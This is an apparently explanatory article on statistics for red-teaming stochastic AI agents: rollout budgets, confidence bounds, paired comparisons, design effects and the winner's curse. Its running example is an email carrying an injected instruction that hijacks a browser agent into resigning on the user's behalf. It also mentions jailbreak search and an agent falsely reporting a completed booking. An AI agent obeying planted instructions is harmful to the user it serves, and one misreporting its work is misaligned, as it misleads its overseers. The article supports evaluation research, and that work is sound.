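# Statistical power and sample budgets in red-teaming agents that behave randomly

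## What a red team estimates when an agent behaves randomly

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. In artificial intelligence, it mostly means searching for inputs that make a model, or an agent that runs on a model, do something its developers or users would not want. An agent acts as well as answers, for example by reading email, clicking through web pages, running programs or moving a robot arm. Red teams traditionally reported examples of bad behaviour, but increasingly they report numbers too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) describes how people use those numbers to rank systems and attacks. Many agents behave differently from one run to the next, even when the test stays the same, so any number that describes such an agent is an estimate, often based on only a handful of runs.

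OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own tests of its browser agent. An attacker sends the user an email with text that directs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the planted text as an instruction, and resigns on the user's behalf. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this kind of attack agent hijacking.

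Suppose a tester restores the inbox and makes the same request ten times. In three runs the agent resigns, and in seven it writes the out-of-office reply. (These counts are invented, but CAISI notes that an agent can produce different results on the same task.) Whether the email is dangerous depends on what the tester wanted to know, and the tester can answer some questions much better than others with ten runs.

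### Inputs, rollouts and rates

The *input* is what the tester controls and varies. Here it is the planted email; elsewhere it might be a prompt, a web page or the arrangement of objects in a simulated kitchen. A *rollout* is one complete run of the agent on one input. A *failure* is the agent doing what the tester hopes to expose. The word always means the agent's failure, which is the attacker's success, but a "success rate" in this literature can refer to either the agent or the attacker. A *stochastic policy* is an agent whose behaviour on the same input can differ between rollouts.

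The *judge* is the program, model or person that decides whether a rollout was a failure. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, a booking agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the resignation case, the judge can check the sent-mail folder, which leaves little room for disagreement. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot's answer would really help a criminal.

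Each input has a *failure probability*, p, which is the long-run share of rollouts on that input that end in failure. A tester can't observe p directly, but can estimate it as k/n after seeing k failures in n rollouts, so three resignations in ten rollouts give an estimate of 0.3. This estimate is imprecise, because an email with p = 0.15 and one with p = 0.5 would each produce exactly three failures in ten rollouts about one time in eight.

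Most published results report an *attack success rate* (ASR), and the name hides a choice of denominator. It suggests the share of attacks that work. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it usually means the share of attack *goals* that the attacker achieves, and one goal may get many attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write ASR@1 for the rate with one attempt per goal and *ASR@N* for the share of goals on which at least one of N attempts produces a failure. If attempts are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

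1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a failure (p = 0.01). Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better.

ASR@1 does not determine ASR@N, because an average over inputs does not show how p varies among them. For example, one set of ten emails might each have p = 0.1, while in another set of ten, one email always works and the other nine never do. Both sets have an ASR@1 of 10%, but the expected ASR@10 is 65% for the first set and still 10% for the second.

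A tester can instead require that all N rollouts fail, which happens with probability p^N. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose this kind of criterion for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They object that the usual protocol treats a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works all ten times.

All of this requires rollouts, and a rollout of an agent can take many steps and model calls. The *sample budget* is the total number of rollouts available, which the tester divides between inputs and repetitions. With a budget of 1,000, the tester can run the agent once on each of 1,000 emails or 100 times on each of ten. The first plan covers more emails but measures the agent's behavior on each one poorly. How to split the budget depends partly on *statistical power*, the probability that a test detects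 an effect of a stated size when the effect exists.

### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so in principle every run should be identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) explain in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that runs still differ because the software that runs the model introduces small numerical differences, through floating-point rounding and the way it groups requests into batches. Agents magnify these differences because each token and each tool's reply becomes part of the context for everything that follows. One changed word in a search query can bring back a different file, and from there the two runs have little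 in common.

The environment also adds variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* lists memory limits that kill a run partway through, time limits, and response times that may vary with the hour. Crashes can mislead a red team, because a run that crashes before the agent opens the planted email looks just like a run in which the agent ignored it. Ten runs in the same overloaded hour are also not independent samples of the agent's behavior, and Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several times and days.

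The attacker may also change the input between attempts. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, generates random variations of a prompt and counts a success if any of them works. OpenAI trained a model to act as an attacker that proposes an injection, sees how a simulated rollout goes, and revises the injection. The resulting rate describes an attacker pursuing a goal, and it may not be close to the failure probability of any single email.

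The judge can also be random, since a language model may give different verdicts on the same text. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example with ten responses, seven plainly harmful and three borderline, in which the judge labels the borderline ones essentially by coin flip. The measured ASR can then range from 70% to 100% even though the attack and the responses stay the same.

Feng and colleagues therefore treat an attempt as one draw from the whole chain of attacker, target model and judge, so p is a property of that chain. If the red team raises the temperature or replaces the judge, the old estimate no longer applies, because it was for a different chain.

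### Four questions

Red teams ask at least four questions about an agent, and much of the confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer another.

A red team may want to know whether a failure can happen at all, meaning whether p is above zero for any input. One genuine failure settles this permanently for that version of the agent. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it isn't presented as a measurement. One failure may be all the evidence a developer needs if the goal is to learn whether a vulnerability exists. However, no finite number of clean rollouts can prove that p is zero.

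To learn how often an agent fails on a given input, a red team has to estimate p itself, and one failure gives little information about it. Nguyen and colleagues write that a successful jailbreak demonstrates a vulnerability without establishing how consistently the attack works. If the agent fails on the first rollout, the tester can rule out p = 0, but an email with p = 0.05 will cause a failure on the first rollout one time in twenty. Searching over many emails makes the problem worse. A tester who tries 1,000 emails once each, all with p = 0.01, should expect about ten failures, and each of those ten emails will look like an effective attack. The difference between a rare failure and a common one matters in practice because, as Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If a thousand agents each read it once, p =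 0.01 means about ten compromised users and p = 0.5 means about five hundred.

*How often does it happen across inputs?* This is the average of p over a population of inputs, which the tester has to specify. Chouldechova and colleagues want the population written down in advance, as a distribution over the goals an attacker might have together with the conditions the attacker works under. A search for bad inputs looks for the worst cases instead of sampling from such a population, so its failure rate is weak evidence of the failure rate on ordinary inputs. Averages also combine harms of very different severity. In CAISI's example, a test suite counts sending a harmless email to a stranger the same as stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

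*Is agent A safer than agent B?* This compares two of the quantities above, and they have to be the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a medical analogy: nobody would accept a drug trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Setting one agent's ASR@1 beside another's ASR@50 is the same mistake. The judge also has to be equally good on both agents. Suppose it catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless rollouts. The rate that the tester should expect to see is then

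t·p + f·(1 − p).

In one of their illustrations, two agents both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first agent, and t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 on the second, the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. More rollouts would only make the tester more confident in this false difference.

One genuine failure, then, answers the first question and almost nothing about the other three.

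### False discoveries and missed failures

A *false discovery* is a reported failure, high-risk input or difference that does not meet the stated criterion when measured properly. It can happen because the judge flagged an agent that did nothing harmful. Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking among many responses can amplify such errors, and the arithmetic is the same as for ASR@N. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless rollouts, independently each time, has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of fifty. Under an "any failure counts" rule, that is the chance that a perfectly safe input goes into the report.

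A failure can also be real but rarer than the stated threshold. If the red team has promised a list of emails that hijack the agent at least half the time, an email with p = 0.1 doesn't belong on it, even if someone did see it hijack the agent once. The same email would be a good discovery for a team that had only asked whether hijacking was possible, which is a good reason to state the criterion before the search starts.

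A claimed difference between agents can also be noise. If a red team runs ten rollouts on each of two identical agents with p = 0.2, their measured rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more about 39% of the time, and readers will be tempted to call one agent safer.

A *missed failure* is an input that meets the criterion but is missing from the results, often because the tester never observes it failing. An email with p = 0.1 produces no failures in five rollouts 59% of the time, and its record then looks the same as a harmless email's.

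Some rules discard other failures that testing has found. A strict rule against false discoveries might count an input only if it fails ten times out of ten. That rule would discard an input with p = 0.8 89% of the time, though few people would call the input safe. A less obvious example is in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) search for simulated scenes in which a robot controller fails often but not always, because they need some successes for training the controller later. They run each scene four times and reset its score to zero if all four rollouts fail. A scene with p = 0.9 fits their aim, but it fails all four rollouts and scores zero about two times in three.

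That search is a form of *quality-diversity search*, which looks for many high-scoring results that differ from one another. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim in red-teaming as exposing distinct ways a system fails rather than one critical case. The search usually stores its results in an archive that sorts inputs into categories, for example by type of attack or tone of the email. An *elitist archive*, the kind the MAP-Elites algorithm uses, keeps the best-scoring input in each category and replaces it only with one that scores higher.

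Replacing an archived email only when a new one scores higher is sensible if scores are exact. But when a score comes from two rollouts, an email with p = 0.2 has a 4% chance of succeeding in both and entering the archive with a perfect score. A search that tries hundreds of emails will find a few of these. If an email with p = 0.8 later appears in the same category, it cannot score higher than two out of two, so the weaker email stays in the archive for the rest of the search.

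## What theory says about a few rollouts and a fixed budget

The simplest model of repeated rollouts on one input is a biased coin. Let k be the number of rollouts and x the number that end in failure. If every rollout has the same failure probability p, and no rollout influences another, the chance of exactly x failures is

C(k, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(k − x),

where C(k, x) is the number of ways to choose x rollouts out of k. This is the binomial distribution, and it is an idealisation. A vendor who updates the model halfway through the test changes p, and an outage that hits several rollouts at once makes them dependent. Still, a test that is too small under the coin model will rarely do better in a messier world.

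### Detecting a failure and measuring its rate

As with ASR@N, the chance of at least one failure in k rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a tester only wants to know whether an input can make the agent fail, that chance is the statistical power of the test.

| Failure probability | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 63% |
| p = 0.05 | 5% | 19% | 72% | 99% |
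| p = 0.1 | 10% | 34% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Four rollouts will usually expose an email that hijacks the agent half the time, but will usually miss one that hijacks it one time in ten. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one hijacking, the tester needs 5 rollouts if the hijack rate is 50%, 29 if it is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%.

Measuring p takes more rollouts than detecting that it is above zero. With k = 4, the estimate x/k can only be 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so it is never exactly right for an email with p = 0.3. For that email, the estimate is 0 about 24% of the time, 25% about 41% of the time, and 50% or more about 35% of the time. Suppose the red team flags every email that fails at least two of four rollouts, hoping to catch those with p of at least 0.5. It will flag about 18% of emails with p = 0.2 and miss about 31% of those with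 p = 0.5.

### What a clean record proves

A record of zero failures can't prove that p is zero, but it does make large values of p implausible. To find the limit, ask which p would give k clean rollouts exactly 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^k = 0.05 gives the upper 95% confidence bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

This comes to about 53% after 4 clean rollouts, 11% after 25 and 3% after 100. So an agent that ignores a planted email in all four rollouts may still obey it about half the time.

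A well-known shortcut is the rule of three, 3/k. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The rule is accurate enough at k = 25, where it gives 12%, and at k = 100, where it gives 3%, but not at k = 4, where it gives 75%. It comes from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that a complication nobody has seen yet may still have a real risk.

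*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public suites of harmful prompts. If a model's true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a suite of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of producing no harmful output. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites in the paper has 2,100. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%.

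If the tester ran each of the 520 prompts once, that last bound limits the average failure rate over prompts like these, but it barely constrains the failure rate of any particular prompt. One prompt in the suite could have p = 0.5 and still have an even chance of passing its only rollout.

The bound also depends on how the tester collected the data. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives it for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text, and the same conditions apply to red-teaming. The tester has to fix the number of trials before seeing any results, because deciding when to stop based on the results requires a different method. The trials also have to be independent, and they may not be if their prompts derive from a common source. Five hundred rewordings of one injection provide far less evidence than 500 independent trials.

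### Intervals for very small samples

When there are some failures, the usual error bar comes from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. The 95% interval is

x/k ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), with p̂ = x/k.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this formula for samples smaller than a few hundred. Its most obvious defect appears when the observed rate is at or near 0 or 100%. If all the rollouts agree, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has zero width and shows no uncertainty, even after only four rollouts. Near those extremes, the interval can also extend below 0 or above 100%.

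Bowyer and colleagues prefer two alternatives: the Wilson interval, which is a corrected version of the normal interval, and a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method initially treats every value of p as equally likely. After x failures in k rollouts, the interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution of p, Beta(1 + x, 1 + k − x). The exact binomial method, Clopper–Pearson, gives the zero-failure bound above. Its intervals contain the true p at least as often as their stated confidence level, but Bowyer and colleagues consider them wider than necessary.

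| Failures in 4 rollouts | Estimate | Normal interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 1% to 52% |
| 1 | 25% | −17% to 67% | 5% to 72% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% to 99% | 15% to 85% |
| 3 | 75% | 33% to 117% | 28% to 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 48% to 99% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true success rates. Even at 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also fell short, as expected, because resampling four clean rollouts can only produce more clean rollouts.

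Four rollouts are too few to be informative, though, whichever formula is used. The Bayesian intervals in the table reflect the uncertainty accurately, but each is at least 50 percentage points wide. For the email that made the agent resign in three rollouts out of ten, the interval runs from 11% to 61%.

### Comparing two agents

A comparison has two sources of noise instead of one, and the difference that matters is often small. Suppose agent A has an ASR of 10% and agent B has 5%, with one rollout on each independently chosen input. The tester wants a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The standard sample-size formula is

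n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))]² / (p_A − p_B)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 sets the power. Here it gives (0.730 + 0.312)²/0.0025, or about 435 trials of each agent. A tester with only 100 trials of each would detect this difference, a halving of the risk, about a quarter of the time.

The number of trials needed depends mostly on the square of the gap between the two agents' rates. Telling 50% from 25% takes about 58 trials of each agent, while telling 10% from 9% takes about 13,500. Low rates also require many trials. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300, even though the risk is halved, as it is between 50% and 25%.

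*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common jailbreak datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use only some of them, sometimes as few as 40 or 50. With 50 prompts per system and attack success rates near one half, an unpaired test needs a gap of about 28 percentage points to reach 80% power. Beyer and colleagues also find that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone.

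With small samples, the conclusion can depend on the choice of test. Suppose agent A fails three out of ten rollouts on some input and agent B fails none out of ten. Fisher's exact test, the traditional choice for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.21, which would not normally count as evidence of a difference. The Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives a 95.5% probability that A has the higher failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues attribute the gap to Fisher's test corresponding to a Bayesian analysis with extremely conservative priors, and they prefer the Bayesian answer. A red team could reasonably use either method, but it should choose before it sees the counts and ideally run more than ten rollouts.

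*Pairing* can cut the cost. If both agents face the same inputs, the tester can take the difference on each input and average those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which is the starting point for much of this literature, gives the gain. Pairing removes

2 · Cov(p_A, p_B)/n

from the variance of the estimated difference, where the covariance measures how far the agents agree on which inputs are dangerous. For the 10% and 5% agents, suppose each email either always works or never does, and that every email that hijacks B also hijacks A. Then about 150 shared emails are enough, instead of 435 for each agent. But if all emails are equally dangerous to A (p = 0.1) and equally dangerous to B (p = 0.05), there is no agreement to exploit and pairing saves nothing. It still costs nothing to do, except in the unusual case where the emails that work on one agent tend to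 fail on the other.

Pairing also makes repeated rollouts more valuable when the set of inputs is fixed, because it cancels the difficulty that both agents have in common and leaves run-to-run randomness as a larger share of the remaining noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this "prediction noise" typically exceeds the paired noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several runs can add a lot of power. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten shrinks the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 percentage points. (The paper reports 13.2 and 7.5 because it uses 1/9 for a variance that its own formula puts at 1/12.) Bjarnason and colleagues recommend this kind of power calculation for deciding how many times to run a coding agent.

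### More inputs or more repetitions

Now suppose the tester has B rollouts to spend on one agent and wants its average failure rate over some population of inputs. The tester draws n inputs at random and runs each k times, so B = nk. The variance of the resulting average is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk).

Here σ_b² is the between-input variance, which measures how much p differs from one input to another. The within-input variance σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p), the random noise in a single rollout. Adding inputs shrinks both terms, but repeating rollouts on the same inputs shrinks only the σ_w² term.

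Replacing n with B/k turns the formula into

(k · σ_b² + σ_w²)/B,

which gets worse as k grows unless all inputs have the same p. So k = 1 is best: with a fixed number of rollouts and a free supply of new inputs, the tester should never run the same one twice. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same result for a different quantity, the similarity between language models, under the same condition that new prompts cost nothing.

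An invented population shows the size of the effect. In 10% of emails p is 0.55, and in the other 90% it is 0.05. The average is 0.1, σ_b² is 0.0225 and σ_w² is 0.0675. With 1,000 rollouts the options look like this:

| Inputs × repetitions | Standard error of the average | Equivalent independent rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.9 points | 1,000 |
| 100 × 10 | 1.7 points | 308 |
| 10 × 100 | 4.8 points | 39 |

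The last plan measures each of its ten emails precisely. But a random ten will often include no dangerous emails, or two or three, so the average depends heavily on which ten are drawn.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The right-hand column of the table comes from the *intraclass correlation*,

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²),

which is the correlation between the outcomes of two rollouts on the same input. If ρ is 0, every input has the same p, and a second rollout on an old input is as informative about the average as a rollout on a new one. If ρ is 1, each input always fails or never does, and the second rollout is a waste of money. In the example ρ is 0.25.

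With m rollouts on each input, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for the same number of independent rollouts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

the *design effect*. Ten rollouts per email at ρ = 0.25 give 3.25, which is why 1,000 rollouts are worth only 308. The same correction applies to the power calculation. The 435 independent trials per agent become about 1,410 rollouts, spread over 141 emails, if the tester runs each email ten times and doesn't pair the agents.

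Ignoring the design effect is a common mistake that makes error bars much too small. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times under each of two prompts. The median ρ was 0.74. It was this high because, on about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Treating the five runs as independent would make the interval for a claim about new problems about half as wide as it should be. When the intervals accounted for clustering, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard could not be reliably ranked.

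These were single-turn coding tasks at a low temperature (0.3), so a red team shouldn't assume that its own ρ is 0.74. An agent that reads a planted email halfway through a long task may behave much less consistently, which would lower ρ and make repeated runs more useful. A red team can estimate ρ with a small pilot, for which Zhou and colleagues suggest two or three runs per problem. One run per problem isn't enough, because it can't distinguish inputs that each fail half the time from an even mix of inputs that always fail and inputs that never do.

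Inputs can also be clustered. Reading-comprehension tests have several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error three times as large on DROP, one such test. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. Red-team suites have the same structure when someone creates the attacks by filling in a few dozen templates. The tester should then count templates as well as emails, and treat each template as a cluster.

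### When inputs cost money

New inputs are seldom free. Someone has to write the injection, build the inbox around it, and check that the judge can recognise a failure. If an input costs c_p and a rollout costs c_g, a budget of C dollars buys n = C/(c_p + k · c_g) inputs. Substituting this into the variance and minimising over k gives the best number of repetitions:

k* = √(σ_w² · c_p/(σ_b² · c_g)).

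In the invented population, σ_w²/σ_b² is 3, so if an email costs as much as 12 rollouts, k* is √(12 × 3), or 6. The tester doesn't need to hit this number exactly, since using 3 or 12 rollouts per email widens the confidence interval by only about 5%. Running each email only once widens it by 39%. On Zhou and colleagues' coding problems, where ρ was higher, repetition became worthwhile once a problem cost more than about 3.5 runs. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%.

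All of this assumes that the inputs are a sample from a larger population. Sometimes they are the whole target, as when a company wants to know how an agent does on its own fixed regression suite. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency that houses CAISI, calls performance on the questions in the set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population they resemble "generalized accuracy" (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). If the suite is the target and the tester runs all of it, the between-input term disappears and the variance is σ_w²/(nk), so only more repetitions can improve precision. If the tester runs only M of the N inputs in a fixed set, the between-input term is multiplied by 1 − M/N, which approaches zero as M approaches N (*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, 2026).

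Prompt wording may be worth varying as well as inputs and repetitions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, between questions, prompt wordings and repeats. The best plan added questions first, then wordings once the questions ran out. It had roughly half the error of a plan that asked every question three times in the same words.

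Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, find a similar limit for agents, using about 30,000 rollouts from public leaderboards. The scaffold, which is the software around a model, affects which model looks best, and most of the benchmarks on one leaderboard had results from only two scaffolds. Even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A red team that wants to make a claim about a model, and not just about one product, has the same problem, and writing more emails doesn't solve it.

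Official guidance is mostly general. NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to choose numbers of test items and trials that balance statistical power against cost. The document gives no formula for this and excludes red-teaming from its scope.

### Certifying a single input

The advice to run every input once works for estimating an average, but not for listing the dangerous inputs. After one rollout, the estimate for each email is either 0 or 100%. The variance of one input's estimate is p(1 − p)/k, which depends on the number of rollouts per input, k, but not on the number of inputs, n. Testing the other 999 emails therefore doesn't improve the estimate for this one unless the tester assumes something about how the emails are related.

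Suppose the red team wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that an email hijacks the agent more than half the time. After k failures in k rollouts, the lower bound on the hijack rate p is 0.05^(1/k). Four straight failures give a bound of 47%, which is slightly too low, and five give 55%, which is enough. But an email with p = 0.8, well above the threshold, has only a 33% chance of producing five failures in a row. To certify such an email nearly every time, the team needs more rollouts and a rule that allows some of them to be clean.

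Certifying safety takes more rollouts. Showing that p is below 1% requires 299 clean rollouts, so a budget of 1,000 covers three emails. An email with p = 0.005 would meet the standard but would produce 299 clean rollouts only 22% of the time. Even estimating a p near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 rollouts, and to within 5 points about 385.

A tester can run some inputs more often than others. *Neyman allocation*, an old method from survey sampling, assigns repetitions in proportion to each input's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so inputs near p = 0.5 get the most. Since p is unknown, *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes two steps: run every question a few times to estimate its standard deviation, then divide the rest of the budget accordingly. This method is meant for estimating an average over a fixed set, and it can lead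 red teams to stop testing an email too early. If an email's attack never succeeds in the first few rollouts, its sample standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns it no more rollouts. With four rollouts in the first step, this happens to an email with p = 0.1 about two times in three.

### Borrowing information from other inputs

Hierarchical Bayesian models use *partial pooling*, a compromise between estimating each input's failure probability separately and lumping all the inputs together. They assume that the failure probabilities come from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from all the data, and pull each input's estimate toward the overall average. The pull is stronger for inputs with fewer rollouts.

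In the simplest version, the common distribution is Beta(a, b), and the estimate for an input with x failures in k rollouts is

(x + a)/(k + a + b).

A Beta distribution with the same mean and ρ as the invented emails has a = 0.3 and b = 2.7. With this distribution as the prior, an email that fails four rollouts out of four has an estimated failure rate of 61% instead of 100%, and one that fails one out of four has 19% instead of 25%. An email with no failures in four has an estimate of 4%, far below the 53% upper bound from its four rollouts alone. The difference comes entirely from knowing that most emails in this population are nearly harmless.

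The shape of the assumed distribution matters too. The invented population has only two kinds of email, and someone who knew that would estimate 55% after four failures out of four and 11% after one. The Beta model gives about the same estimate in the first case and nearly double in the second.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits richer versions, with repeats inside questions, questions inside subject areas, and several models at once. They recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional tests are unreliable. It takes more work because the analyst has to choose prior distributions and check that the fitting procedure has converged.

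NIST uses a related family, generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models and finds that they often give narrower intervals than plain averages but require more assumptions. They also separate the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. The best split between inputs and repetitions would therefore differ between the two tasks, despite the similar averages.

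For red-teaming, the weak point is the assumption of a common distribution. This assumption is plausible when a tester draws emails at random from one generator, but much less so when an attacker has repeatedly refined one email. Pulling that email's estimate toward the average of its weaker earlier versions could hide the failure the red team was looking for.

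## What theory says about picking the worst inputs from many

Red teams rarely report a random input. They try many and report the ones that failed most often, and this choice changes what the failure rates mean. Suppose a red team runs an agent four times on each of 800 emails and, unknown to the team, every email has the same failure probability, p = 0.1. The chance that a given email produces three or four failures is

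4 · 0.1³ · 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037,

so about three of the 800 emails will show a failure rate of 75% or more. Those three are no more dangerous than the other 797. If the team reports them as its worst findings, it overstates their failure rate at least sevenfold, and a developer who blocks them has removed three eight-hundredths of the problem.

### The winner's curse

This is the *winner's curse*: a result that someone chose for its high estimate tends to be an overestimate. It doesn't require any mistake in the individual measurements. Let p̂ᵢ be the observed failure rate on input i. Each p̂ᵢ is right on average. Now let w be the input with the highest observed rate. That rate is at least as high as the observed rate of the truly worst input, because w won, so on average it is at least the largest true p. The largest true p is in turn at least as large as the true p of whichever input won.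 Therefore

E[p̂_w] ≥ max pᵢ ≥ E[p_w],

and the winner's observed rate is too high on average unless the noise never affects which input wins.

The size of the error depends on the number of candidates, n, and the number of rollouts on each, k. An observed rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/k). If the errors are roughly normal, the chance that any one of them exceeds t standard errors is very roughly e^(−t²/2). Among n candidates, about one should therefore reach the t at which n · e^(−t²/2) = 1, which is t = √(2 ln n). When all candidates have the same p, the winner's excess is about

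√(p(1 − p)/k) · √(2 ln n).

The exact averages for p = 0.1 are below. Every entry would be 10% without the winner's curse.

| Candidates | k = 4 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 21% | 15% |
| 100 | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| 800 | 76% | 36% | 21% |

The formula is nearly exact for 800 candidates with 100 rollouts each, where it predicts an excess of 11 percentage points. With four rollouts each, it predicts 55 points but the true figure is 66, because errors in such small samples are far from normally distributed. Adding candidates always increases the excess, but slowly, because the excess grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Halving the excess takes about four times as many rollouts per candidate. Elitist archives repeat this selection many times.

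### Screening, then confirming

In practice, some emails are more likely than others to cause a failure, and the red team wants to find them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails have a failure probability of p = 0.5 and the other 950 have p = 0.02. The team runs each email four times, for a total of 4,000 rollouts, and flags every email that produces at least one failure. An email with p = 0.5 has a 94% chance of being flagged, and one with p = 0.02 has an 8% chance. Because there are 19 times as many low-risk emails, the team flags about 74 of them and only 47 of the dangerous ones. If only emails with a failure probability near one half count as true discoveries, about 61% of the flags are false.

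The team could instead require two failures in four rollouts. That cuts the false flags to about 2, but it also misses about 16 of the 50 dangerous emails. With four rollouts, no threshold keeps both false flags and misses low.

Using the lenient rule first and then collecting more data on the emails it flags works much better. The team re-runs each of the 121 flagged emails 20 times, for 2,420 extra rollouts, and keeps those that fail at least four of the new rollouts. An email with p = 0.5 is kept 99.9% of the time, and one with p = 0.02 is kept about 0.06% of the time.

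| Rule | Rollouts | Dangerous emails kept (of 50) | Low-risk emails kept (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 failure in 4 | 4,000 | 47 | 74 |
| At least 2 failures in 4 | 4,000 | 34 | 2 |
| At least 2 failures in 6 | 6,000 | 45 | 5 |
| At least 1 in 4, then at least 4 in 20 | 6,420 | 47 | 0.04 |

The third row shows that the improvement comes mostly from which emails get the extra rollouts. Spreading about the same budget evenly gives a list with about five false flags and two fewer dangerous emails. But the confirmation stage can't recover the three dangerous emails that never failed in the first four rollouts, so the first stage has to be lenient.

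This example is also easier than most real searches because it has no emails with intermediate values of p. An email with p = 0.2 would pass the second stage 59% of the time. A team that expects such emails has to decide in advance whether it wants them on the list, and may need more than 20 rollouts to separate them from the rest.

### Correcting for many tests

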